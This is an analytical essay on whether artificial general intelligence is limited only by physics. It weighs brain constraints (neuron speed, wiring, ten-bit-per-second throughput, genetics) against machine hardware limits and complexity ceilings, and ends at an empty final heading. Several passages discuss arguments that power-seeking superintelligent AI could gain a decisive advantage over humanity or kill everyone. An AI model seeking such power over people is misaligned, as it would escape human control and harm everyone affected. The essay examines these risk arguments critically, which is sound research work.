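# Is the capability of artificial general intelligence bounded only by physical limits? A comparison with the limits on human intellect

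## What does it mean to say that only physics limits a machine's intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. A superintelligence far exceeds people at virtually all of them. Some researchers who worry about such machines argue that only the laws of physics limit how intelligent a machine could become, and how much harm it could do. They reason that a human brain has to fit inside a skull, run on food and signal through slow cells, while a computer has none of these constraints. Critics answer that other limits stop a machine long before the physical ones, or that "more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning.

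As a list of premises and conclusions, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. All human thinking, even in groups and with tools, depends on one biological organ, the brain.
2. The brain's constraints are peculiar to that organ, and they are much tighter than the limits physics sets on processing information.
3. A general machine intelligence need not share the brain's constraints.
4. So such a machine could be much more capable than any person.
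5. A more capable machine could bring about more in the world, so the harm it could do might also go much further.

The most careful version of this claim is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith calls the brain "an extremely specific and limited organ" and thinks it very likely that minds without its constraints could learn and reason much better than people do. He points out that cognitive ability already varies a lot between people and between species, and that machines already outperform people at particular tasks such as arithmetic and games. This is only background to his argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, which needs six further premises, about incentives, control and so on. In 2021 he put the chance that all six would hold by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

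The philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly appealed to physics in his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, transcribed by Amara. He said that machines can ultimately process information far beyond what biological tissue allows, and that "this comes down to physics." Transistors switch billions of times a second, compared with perhaps 200 firings for a neuron, and a computer can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit in a skull.

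The statistician I. J. Good had earlier reached a similar conclusion without relying on physics. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He described how machines could become more intelligent but left open how far this could go. Bostrom and Carlsmith argue that the limit is high, but they need a separate account of how machines would approach it.

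Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, make the strongest claim. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of If Anyone Builds It, the book's online supplement, they write that in every respect in which brains fall short of physical limits, "machines could get near those limits."

Step 5 moves from capability to power. Capability is what a system can work out or plan when someone gives it a task. Power is what the system can bring about in the world, which depends on capability, resources, access and other people. Bostrom supports the step by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Pound for pound, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends mostly on what humans do. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument suggestive but "far from airtight." Chimpanzees are much more intelligent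 than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, and a lone human without any education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of humans' advantage over other animals seems to come from culture and accumulated technology, so the step from capability to power needs its own support. Carlsmith provides some of it by definition, since the systems he worries about are those that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research or military strategy.

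### Three readings of the claim

"Only physics limits it" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- *Headroom:* physics permits minds much more capable than a human brain.
- *No other ceiling:* nothing except physics puts an upper bound on what a machine can do.
- *Arrival:* a real machine would actually get close to the physical limits.

Headroom is a weak claim about what is possible, and it is hard to deny. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) challenges it in *The AI Cargo Cult*, asking what evidence there is that humans are not the limit of intelligence. Chess is some evidence, since engines play it far better than any human ever has. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives a more general reason: the level of human ability is an accident of evolution, set by constraints such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull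 that fits through a birth canal. It would be an odd coincidence if those constraints had also produced the best possible reasoner.

The claim that only physics limits a machine's intelligence is false, at least as it stands. Complexity theory, the mathematics of how much work a problem takes, also sets limits, and more energy or a better chip can't remove them. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect machines to pass the human level, but they hold that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" because it would face both kinds of limit.

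Arrival is by far the strongest of the three. It requires the headroom to exist, along with a working design, chips, data, money and somebody who wants to keep going. The speed of light is an upper bound on aircraft, since no aircraft can exceed it however well it is built, but drag and the price of fuel stop aircraft from going faster long before they reach it. The limit that stops a particular system first is its binding limit, and it may lie far below the upper bound.

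In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) noted that physics limits how much information a given volume and a given amount of energy can hold (the Bekenstein bound), then more or less set the point aside. He wrote that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, "loses its credibility long before we reach absolute physical limits." Studies of what is physically feasible can show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, but not when.

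Bostrom's TED talk moves more quickly from physical potential to the prediction that machines will surpass humans. He begins by saying that the potential for superintelligence lies dormant in matter and that scientists may learn to awaken it this century. Less than a minute and a half later, he tells the audience that "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." Physics supports the claim about dormant potential, but the remark about the train rests on an intuition that the distance from a dull person to a brilliant one is tiny on the scale of possible minds.

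Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how much faster than a person a machine could think. Transistors switch on and off billions of times a second, while by their figures the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in series to do the work of a single neural spike, it would still think 10,000 times faster than a person, on hardware that existed in 2025. This seems a fair estimate of how much room there is for greater speed, and the thousand is meant to be generous. (It covers the work of passing a spike along. How much computation goes into a neuron's "decision" to fire is unsettled, though they would be surprised if that took well over a thousand steps in series.) But the calculation assumes a machine that already thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this when they say that computers will be far faster than people not long after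 someone works out how to make them do the right sort of computation at all. Working that out is a problem of science and engineering that can't be solved from facts about transistors alone. Speed may not even be the main factor. Bostrom (2014) guessed in *Superintelligence* that better architectures and learning algorithms could matter more than raw speed and memory, while admitting that they are harder to predict.

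AI could be worth worrying about even if it never reached the physical limits, because a machine that stopped a millionth of the way there could still be far beyond any person. Genewein and colleagues defend a claim of about this strength. They argue that AI is unlikely to level off at or near the human level, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems, because digital systems can copy themselves along with everything they have learned, pool their experience and run faster on better hardware. Diminishing returns or hard limits on computing may then decide where AI does level off. The argument therefore depends on whether the limits that apply in practice are above human level and by how much, which "only physics" describes poorly.

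### The ceilings below physics

The philosopher Toby Ord has drawn up the most useful list of places where the climb might stop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is mostly about the mathematics of AI that improves AI, but toward the end it sets out the ceilings such a process could hit, roughly from the highest to the lowest:

1. *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a lopsided game, and it might find chaotic systems or other agents impossible to predict.
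2. *Intelligence per unit of resource.* With the best possible algorithms and hardware, a mind still has only so much matter and energy to work with. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and spreading beyond it is slow.
3. *The type of hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. *The type of algorithm.* The best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other method could do with the same computing power.
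5. *Training data.* People never write down a lot of what they know, so a very intelligent system could lack certain skills because it had nothing to learn them from.
6. *Earlier stalls.* The process might give out before any of these, because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

Only the ceiling on intelligence per unit of resource is a physical limit in the sense relevant to the argument. The ceiling on intelligence itself would mostly remain even if energy were unlimited, and the ceilings from silicon down depend on particular technologies. Ord observes that people discussing self-improving AI sometimes tacitly assume that it will reach the highest ceiling, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. An intelligence explosion that ended at the best possible neural network might fall well short of that, and two explosions might end at different levels.

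People can move the lower ceilings, but not the top two. In 1998 Bostrom expected chipmakers to reach the physical limit of then-current silicon technology in about 2007. This didn't trouble him much, because computing had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. A ceiling on one type of hardware applies only while people keep using that type, so a proponent of the argument can call the lower ceilings delays. I think that is partly fair, but nothing guarantees that a successor is within reach, and someone has to find and pay for each one.

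Whether there is a ceiling at all can depend on the measure. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable at its task, its mean time between failures goes to infinity, while the share of answers it gets right reaches 100%. Ord uses this example to warn that an infinite score need not mean unlimited intelligence, and may only mean that the machine can solve every problem in a narrow set.

### Why generality matters

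Chess is a set of problems that could run out in this way. A chess engine running on the most powerful computer that physics allows could at best play perfectly, and more computing power would not improve its play after that. It would still lose to a grandmaster if it started a queen and two rooks down, and it could only play chess. Such an engine is conventional, or narrow, AI, which handles one task or a small range of them.

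Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, compare two game-playing machines, Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Deep Blue could find winning chess moves but couldn't play checkers, let alone drive to the store for milk. AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, and a variant of its algorithm broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games. That algorithm couldn't drive to the store either, but it was more general than Deep Blue. Generality therefore comes in degrees, though they admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of it. As a rule of thumb, they judge it more by how much a system can learn than by how much it already knows. Similarly, a newcomer who studies a town's map may take longer to reach the hardware store than one who memorizes the route to each shop, but can get anywhere in town.

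Generality matters to the argument about physics because a general system can work on other problems, including its own limits. If silicon is the obstacle, it can work on a replacement for silicon. This is Good's reasoning about machine design again. Without that reasoning, premise 3 would be much less interesting, because a machine free of the brain's constraints could still be limited by constraints of its own.

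The distinction is not quite that clean, because narrow systems have also helped to lift limits. Ord's examples of AI speeding up AI research include a 2022 system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. People chose the problem for this narrow system and applied the result, whereas a general system could in principle also choose the problem.

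Today's broad models are also hard to classify. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* that GPT-5 still reasoned less generally than a human child. They placed the world about halfway between "AIs are clearly dumber than humans" and "it depends on what you ask." That assessment dated quickly. Genewein and colleagues report that frontier models have since, at considerable cost, produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They nonetheless describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. They think the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, so there may never be a machine whose intelligence merely equals a person's.

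When a system's abilities are this uneven, a single observation shows little about its general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that strange errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a brilliant score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities.

### Does "smarter than human" mean anything?

Kelly's main objection is that the claim is meaningless. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, not a single quantity like loudness. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which is more than any person can manage, and a pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. So Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He expects machines that think differently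 from people and exceed them in many ways, but no single machine that does everything better, because engineering always involves tradeoffs and specialized minds will outperform one built to do everything.

Kelly is right about ordering, but he takes the point too far. Two things that differ in many ways can still be compared when one is better in nearly all of them. Carlsmith's example is that a mansion can be preferable to a shack, even though many dimensions determine how good a house is to live in. Definitions of superintelligence require roughly this kind of broad advantage. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Genewein and colleagues set the bar much higher, at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.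 Both definitions exclude a machine that is better than humans at some things and worse at others, and applying them doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

Without a scale for intelligence, a claim such as "a thousand times smarter than a human" has no settled meaning, even when "smarter" does. For example, chess engines have improved roughly linearly by Elo rating, the standard chess score. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, as Ord points out, and on that measure the same engines have improved exponentially. It is unclear which description is better.

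Kelly's tradeoffs apply when resources are fixed, so a brain that gets better at one thing may have to get worse at another. A machine with a warehouse and a power station can use more resources for every task at once, so tradeoffs don't stop it from beating a brain at every task, even if some specialist machine beats it at each one.

A related objection is that humans aren't general either, so "general intelligence" was never a real target. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, but he is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program. The paper also cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best for every problem, and adds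 that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already responded to LeCun in public, accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis argued that brains can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and said it is amazing that people invented chess at all. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough time or memory, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

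They are probably right about the sliver, but it isn't clear that much follows from it. The theorem treats every conceivable problem as equally likely, and as the researcher François Chollet has noted, the problems in this universe are distributed very differently. A machine could be better than people at everything people care about and still fail at nearly all the problems in the theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to agree, since they want the field to replace AGI with the goal of building a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. In proposing this, they concede most of what is needed to support premise 4.

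Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, also holds that humans aren't general, but is much more worried. People can't think well in four dimensions or recover a password from the sound of typing, though narrow AI can already do the latter. If human ability covers only a small part of what is learnable, a truly general machine would be a superintelligence from the start. Yampolskiy adds that an AI wouldn't have to be general to be dangerous, because superiority in a few strategic domains would be enough.

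The best reply to the objections about dimensions is that a strong lead on one or two dimensions may give a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares also make this reply, using the Spanish conquistadors as an example, which seems to me a mixed one.

 

The conquistadors had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered, but they also had help from smallpox and many thousands of local allies. Their success is good evidence that a modest advantage can be decisive, but it does little to show that the advantage has to be intelligence.

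The reply also weakens the original argument. If a lead in a few strategic domains is enough, AI could become dangerous before it reaches general intelligence, and the distance to the physical limits hardly matters. The danger then depends on which domains those are and how much power a lead in them would bring. Carlsmith's candidates are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The list seems a reasonable guess about where power comes from in today's world, but it has very little to do with physics.

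## What limits a single human mind, and which of those limits would a machine share?

The argument from physics assumes that a machine would escape the brain's constraints. It would escape some completely, such as the limit that the birth canal places on head size. Others, such as heat and signal delay, apply to anything that computes, but brains and machines differ in how far they can work around them.

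### Neurons, wiring and the size of the brain

A neuron passes on information by firing, which means sending a short electrical pulse down a fiber called the axon. Bostrom's figure of 200 firings a second and Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 100 are peak rates. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average only a few firings a second, according to the Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Energy is one reason for the low average. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. In *Evolution of the human brain*, the neuroscientist Hofman (2014) reports an estimate that this energy budget can support about seven firings a second, averaged over all the axons. The budget is small in absolute terms. Hofman puts it at about 15 watts for the whole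 brain, though 20 is the more usual figure.

Signals also travel slowly. They spread sideways within a cat's visual cortex at 0.1 to 0.5 meters a second, according to measurements collected in *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells in the superficial*. A modeling study, *Compensating for thalamocortical synaptic loss in Alzheimer's disease*, uses 0.15 meters a second for bare axons and 1 meter a second for axons coated with myelin, a fatty insulation. At 0.15 meters a second, a signal takes about ten milliseconds to travel a millimeter and a half. The fastest axons carry signals across the whole cortex in one to five milliseconds, but they are thick. Speed in a myelinated axon rises roughly in proportion to its diameter, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, so faster wiring takes up more room.

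A bigger brain isn't necessarily a better one, partly because more of it has to be wiring. If every one of *U* processing units had its own line to every other, the brain would need *U*(*U* − 1) connections, and doubling the units would roughly quadruple the wiring. Real brains have far fewer connections, about a thousand for each module of the human cortex on Hofman's estimate. Even so, white matter, the long-distance wiring, grows from 9% of the brain in a pygmy marmoset to about 35% in a human. Hofman's model predicts about half in a primate with a brain twice the human size. Signals also take longer to travel longer distances, and thicker axons shorten the delays but push everything further apart. Folding the cortex more tightly keeps the connections short until the folds become too narrow for the wiring to get in and out. A larger brain would also need cooler or faster-flowing blood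 to carry off its heat.

Hofman calculates that processing capacity would peak at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimeters, two to three times the present size, and then fall. Using a 1995 model that Hofman reviews, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick estimated that the best size is about twice the present one and that the human brain is only 20–30% below the optimum. These figures are extrapolations from living primates and assume that the brain's basic design stays the same. Hofman's peak is the size at which the parts of the brain below the cortex have the most volume in his model, which is a rather indirect measure of thinking power.

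Wiring limits brain growth before the skull or the energy supply does. Hofman doubts that childbirth holds back brain growth, and thinks heat and energy alone would not stop it until the brain was at least ten times larger. Computer engineers also struggle with wiring, delay and heat, but electronic signals travel more than a million times faster than those in any axon, and engineers can add water cooling and a power station.

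### Are people near the biological maximum?

Factors other than size also make some brains better than others. The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that human genes allow for far greater ability than anyone has ever had. He cites the psychologist Anne Roe, who tested 64 eminent scientists in the 1950s and found median scores about four standard deviations above average, a level that fewer than one person in 10,000 reaches. He also cites a long-running study of gifted children, in which those who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 at age 13 went on to earn more doctorates, patents and tenured posts than those who only just made the top 1%. These findings suggest that greater ability keeps helping up to the highest levels measured.

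The genetic argument starts from the assumption that *N* genetic variants affect intelligence, each adding or subtracting a small fixed amount. By chance alone, people will typically differ from the average by about √*N* helpful variants, which is one standard deviation. Hsu estimates *N* at roughly 10,000, which makes a standard deviation about 100 variants. John von Neumann, the mathematician whom many colleagues thought the quickest mind they had met, might have been six standard deviations above average, with some 600 more helpful variants than the average person. Someone with nearly all the helpful variants would be about 100 standard deviations above average. That combination is so unlikely to arise by chance that no such person has ever lived. Plant breeders have produced a smaller shift of this kind in maize. After more than 100 generations of selection, the high-oil and low-oil strains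 differ by 32 of the original standard deviations, and the gap was still growing.

The figure of 100 looks too high even on Hsu's own numbers, because it leaves out how common the variants are. In an example elsewhere in the paper, each harmful variant has a frequency of 10%, so the average person carries 1,000 of the 10,000, and one standard deviation is about 33 variants. Removing all 1,000 would raise the average person by about 30 standard deviations.

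Thirty standard deviations would still be extraordinary, but that estimate assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed. Hsu gives good reasons to think they add up among living people, who differ from one another by a few standard deviations, but a genome with no harmful variants would be very different from any of theirs. It is also unclear what a person with a test score 30 standard deviations above the average could do.

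Hofman writes about how large a primate brain can usefully get and Hsu about how well-made it can be, so their claims are compatible. The most likely reading is that people fall well short of the biological maximum, and that a brain at that maximum would still have slow axons and run on a few tens of watts.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister use people's behavior to estimate how much information a person can take in and act on each second. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second.

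Slow fingers do not explain the low rate, since people are also slow at taking information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. A recent record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A champion who memorized the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Top players of the video game StarCraft reach 10 bits a second.

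The figure of ten bits a second is best taken as an order of magnitude, because estimates vary. Zheng and Meister's own survey gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. The rate for speech depends heavily on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) gives about 39 bits a second by speech sounds but only about 13 by words. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain and how brief their stimuli were, and concluded that people can select and prioritize information at only 3 or 4 bits a second.

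The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but only about one bit in a hundred million affects what the person does. This seems to be partly because people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suspect that this limit goes back to early animals, whose brains had to steer one body toward one smell. A computer has no such history, and it can examine many possibilities at once if it has enough processors.

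The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but expects much higher rates if unconscious activities such as walking are included (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). In a later comment, described in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the control of movement carries most of the information a person handles. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) takes ten bits a second to be the pace at which people update their high-level goals. For example, someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn, and leaves the grip and finger movements to practiced routines.

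Jiang's reading makes the number less mysterious and less damning. The rate measures how fast a person can take things in and make choices, not how good the choices are. A mathematician who thinks for a year and writes a one-page proof produces almost no bits per second. The limit matters much more for somebody who wants to read a whole library or supervise a thousand projects at once.

This limit also seems hard to remove. Elon Musk's company Neuralink is developing brain implants partly because Musk thinks communicating with our fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant he would still communicate with the computer at about ten bits a second, which a telephone can already handle. Jiang expects real gains from implants at first and then diminishing ones, because the user still has to form and confirm each intention. Jiang also points out that mammal brains grew several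 thousandfold over evolution while their rhythms barely changed, perhaps because muscle speed stayed the same. But nobody has ruled out a faster stream of thought that ordinary behavior can't reveal.

The bottleneck may even have helped people. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that because people can say so little, they have to build deep models of the world and of one another to communicate at all. A machine with no bottleneck might never need to form such abstractions. AI models seem to acquire many of them from training on human text, but Genewein and colleagues are not sure that this is enough.

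### Memory, copying and lifespan

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with more compute. The table compares each with the human case, using figures from Xie and Alanwar and from Zheng and Meister.

| Advantage | A machine | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Takes in several books within seconds | Reads non-fiction at about 238 words a minute |
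| Processing speed | Can use more compute to reason faster, or along more lines at once | Has one train of thought, at a fixed pace |
| Working memory and memorization | Can memorize large parts of the internet | Holds about seven chunks in mind at once |
| Change of hardware | Can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running | Has one brain for life |
| Exact copying | Can be backed up, paused and duplicated with everything it has learned | Takes most of what they know to the grave |
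| Shared experience | Copies can pool what each has learned, even the raw adjustments to their networks | Explains things in words, at tens of bits a second |

The limit of seven chunks is less strict than it sounds, because experts learn to pack more into each chunk. Chess masters remember whole boards this way. Lifespan is harder to get around. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorized at full speed, day and night, for 100 years would store less than four gigabytes, which fits on a thumb drive. Sleeping eight hours a night would reduce that by a third.

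The next person then has to start almost from the beginning. Jiang uses piano playing to explain why nobody can simply write a skill into another brain. A pattern of activity from one pianist's cortex would have to fit the other person's hands, muscles and earlier experience. Books and schools make up for much of this, but words are an inexact way to copy a mind. Xie and Alanwar describe a study in which 100 people had 5 to 13 measurably different meanings for an ordinary noun such as "penguin", and each person assumed that the others meant the same thing.

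Copying looks like the most important of the six advantages. Training the first machine that can do a job may take months and cost a lot of money, but making a second takes only as long as copying a file. The drawback is that a trick that fools one copy will probably fool them all. Sharing experience is also less complete than the table suggests. Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's actions doesn't always contain enough information to learn how to make good decisions.

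### Could a machine think 10,000 times faster?

Yudkowsky and Soares get their figure of 10,000 by dividing ten million by 1,000. A transistor that switches a billion times a second can switch ten million times between two firings of a fast neuron, and they allow 1,000 switches in a row for each firing.

In the device that Yudkowsky and Soares describe on If Anyone Builds It, each neuron has its own set of transistors, perhaps hundreds, and fixed circuits work out which neurons fire next. They admit that the simplest version would be too crude to do what a brain does, and that it couldn't learn because its rules would be part of the wiring. They offer the figure as a lower bound on what physics permits, and they don't claim that any existing AI runs like this.

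AI models think much more slowly than the clock speeds of their processors suggest. Ege Erdil (2024) explains why in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Most AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which have no separate circuit for each connection in the model. Instead, a GPU fetches numbers from memory, multiplies large grids of them together, stores the results and moves on to the next layer. On Nvidia's A100 chip, one read from the nearest memory takes about 30 clock ticks, and one from the next level takes 200 to 350. A grid multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A language model with 100 layers needs at least 200 of these in sequence to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. That comes to about 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

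At a billion ticks a second, a chip goes through 20 million consecutive ticks in the 20 milliseconds it takes to produce one token. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed 1,000 ticks for a neural firing. Tokens and firings are different kinds of things, so the comparison is inexact, but the extra ticks roughly cancel the 10,000-fold speed advantage. Using more chips lets a company serve more users at once but does much less to speed up each user's response, because the model must produce each token before it can start on the next.

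At 50 tokens a second, which Erdil equates with about 20 words, a model writes ten times as fast as Zheng and Meister's typist, or about 100 bits a second on their measure. Erdil concluded that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. That goes too far, since a tenfold difference is meaningful. One commenter objected that whenever AI has managed to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil replied that "far faster" covers everything from about 20 times faster for writing text to ten billion times or more for multiplying numbers. Chess is a counterexample to the commenter's claim, because in 1997 a program on an ordinary computer could match the best human players only if it had vastly more time to think.

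Those chips are old now, but faster ones don't easily make the estimate correct. A model that produced 1,000 tokens a second, twenty times Erdil's figure, would be about 200 times faster than the typist, though it might use many of those tokens to reason before it answered.

Finished work is probably a better test of speed than tokens. For example, a model translated a 500,000-line program in under two weeks. At 30 characters a line, a typist working nonstop at 120 words a minute would need about 17 days just to type that much text. The model therefore translated the program faster than a person could have typed it, which is remarkable but still far from 10,000 times human speed.

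An engineer who replied to Erdil proposed hardware closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, with a separate multiplier for every connection in the model, and thought it could run about a million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take some 310,000 times as many multipliers as Nvidia's H100 chip contains. Erdil answered that distance would then become a problem again. A single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers, about ten times the number of synapses in a brain, would cover some two square kilometers, and light would take so long to cross it that its clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer would instead divide the work among thousands of smaller chips, which would keep the clocks fast but leave the delay between chips. Larger hardware therefore has longer delays, much as a larger cortex does, although even the single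 large chip would tick 3,000 times for each firing of a fast neuron.

### Where the brain still leads

The brain is very energy-efficient. By Erdil's rough estimate, an H100 chip does about as much calculation per second as a brain, but it draws 700 watts while the brain draws 20. Genewein and colleagues also list energy use as a possible drawback of digital minds, since analog computing, which represents numbers directly as physical quantities such as voltages, could in principle use less energy.

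The size of the brain's lead in energy efficiency depends on what one counts. A typist's brain uses about 10 joules per word typed. A model that fits on one H100 and writes 20 words a second for a single user uses about 35. If the same chip serves a dozen users at once, the machine uses less energy per word than the typist. Large models occupy many chips, however, which raises the energy per word again. A person composing text, rather than copying it as the typist does, also uses far more energy per word.

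People also learn language from far fewer words than machines do. Xie and Alanwar report that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, while a large language model trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. He estimates that a four-year-old has already received about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, roughly fifty times as much data as the largest collections of training text contain.

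Zheng and Meister's work suggests that very little of this visual input stays in the brain. In their example, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. This reorganized their visual cortex but taught them only that most edges are close to vertical, which amounts to about two bits. Evolution also supplies some information, though the whole human genome holds less than a gigabyte. Neither source obviously explains how a child learns to talk from so few words, so the human advantage in learning language looks real. A machine can compensate by reading more than any person could in a thousand lifetimes, but that works much less well in a new field of research, where there may be only a few hundred pages to read.

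## Do tools and institutions lift the limits on human intellect?

People rarely rely on their brains alone. They use a phone to multiply ten-digit numbers and ask a lawyer about hard legal questions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this undermines the usual comparison between a human mind and a machine, because what people can do with tools keeps growing. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, with people and organizations in control. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized."

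### Intelligence and power

Arguments about superintelligence often place species on a ladder, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and AI far above. Narayanan and Kapoor think the ladder measures the wrong thing. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they write that AI's effects depend on power, "the ability to modify one's environment." Human power has grown enormously over the past few thousand years, while human brains have hardly changed. Technology caused that growth, so biology doesn't fix what people can do, and AI is one more technology that adds to it. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), quotes their conclusion that nobody can usefully call AI "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI."

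The idea that tools extend the mind is older than AI. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, quoted in Telangana Today, called literacy and numeracy "profound and far-reaching cognitive enhancement" in 2011. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene points out that education has put Newton's greatest achievements within reach of any student of physics and algebra. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large AI models, like writing, print and internet search, let people use information that others have accumulated. This describes a chatbot answering a question fairly well, but it fits less well with an AI agent that rewrites a large program over several days.

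Dehaene also thinks that genes tightly limit learning. In his view, people never gain entirely new abilities, and education only adapts existing brain networks. The argument from physics similarly allows for tools, since its first premise is that all human thinking, even in groups and with tools, depends on the brain. So both sides can agree that tools help a great deal, but they disagree about how often the brain limits a person who has good tools.

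Narayanan and Kapoor think human ability is seldom limited by computation. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. A faster thinker wins at chess, but there may not be much room to write a better letter, and a medical researcher often lacks facts that only a trial can supply. Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess." In their essay, he and Kapoor use "irreducible error" to mean error that chance makes unavoidable, and they think people are already close to that limit in many areas, including forecasting and persuasion.

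The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. It argues that some geniuses regularly outdo others and that better methods keep raising the best human performance. This reply is effective because it uses Narayanan and Kapoor's own premise that technology keeps improving what people can do. If that is true, the experts of 1980 were not near the limit, and it would be quite a coincidence if the experts of 2025 were.

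*AI is Not Normal Technology* gives protein structure prediction as an example. By its figures, people got stuck at about 40% accuracy, and then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The people who got stuck were already using computers and programs they had written for the purpose, so AlphaFold beat people with tools. (They were tools of an earlier kind, of course, and people now use AlphaFold too.)

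The same reply argues that technology itself came from intelligence. It accepts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, but adds that they hire the physicists. AI systems also use tools already, and they draw on other minds, since much of their knowledge comes from human writing. If tools raise the limits on human ability, they can do the same for a machine.

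### Could some truths be beyond us?

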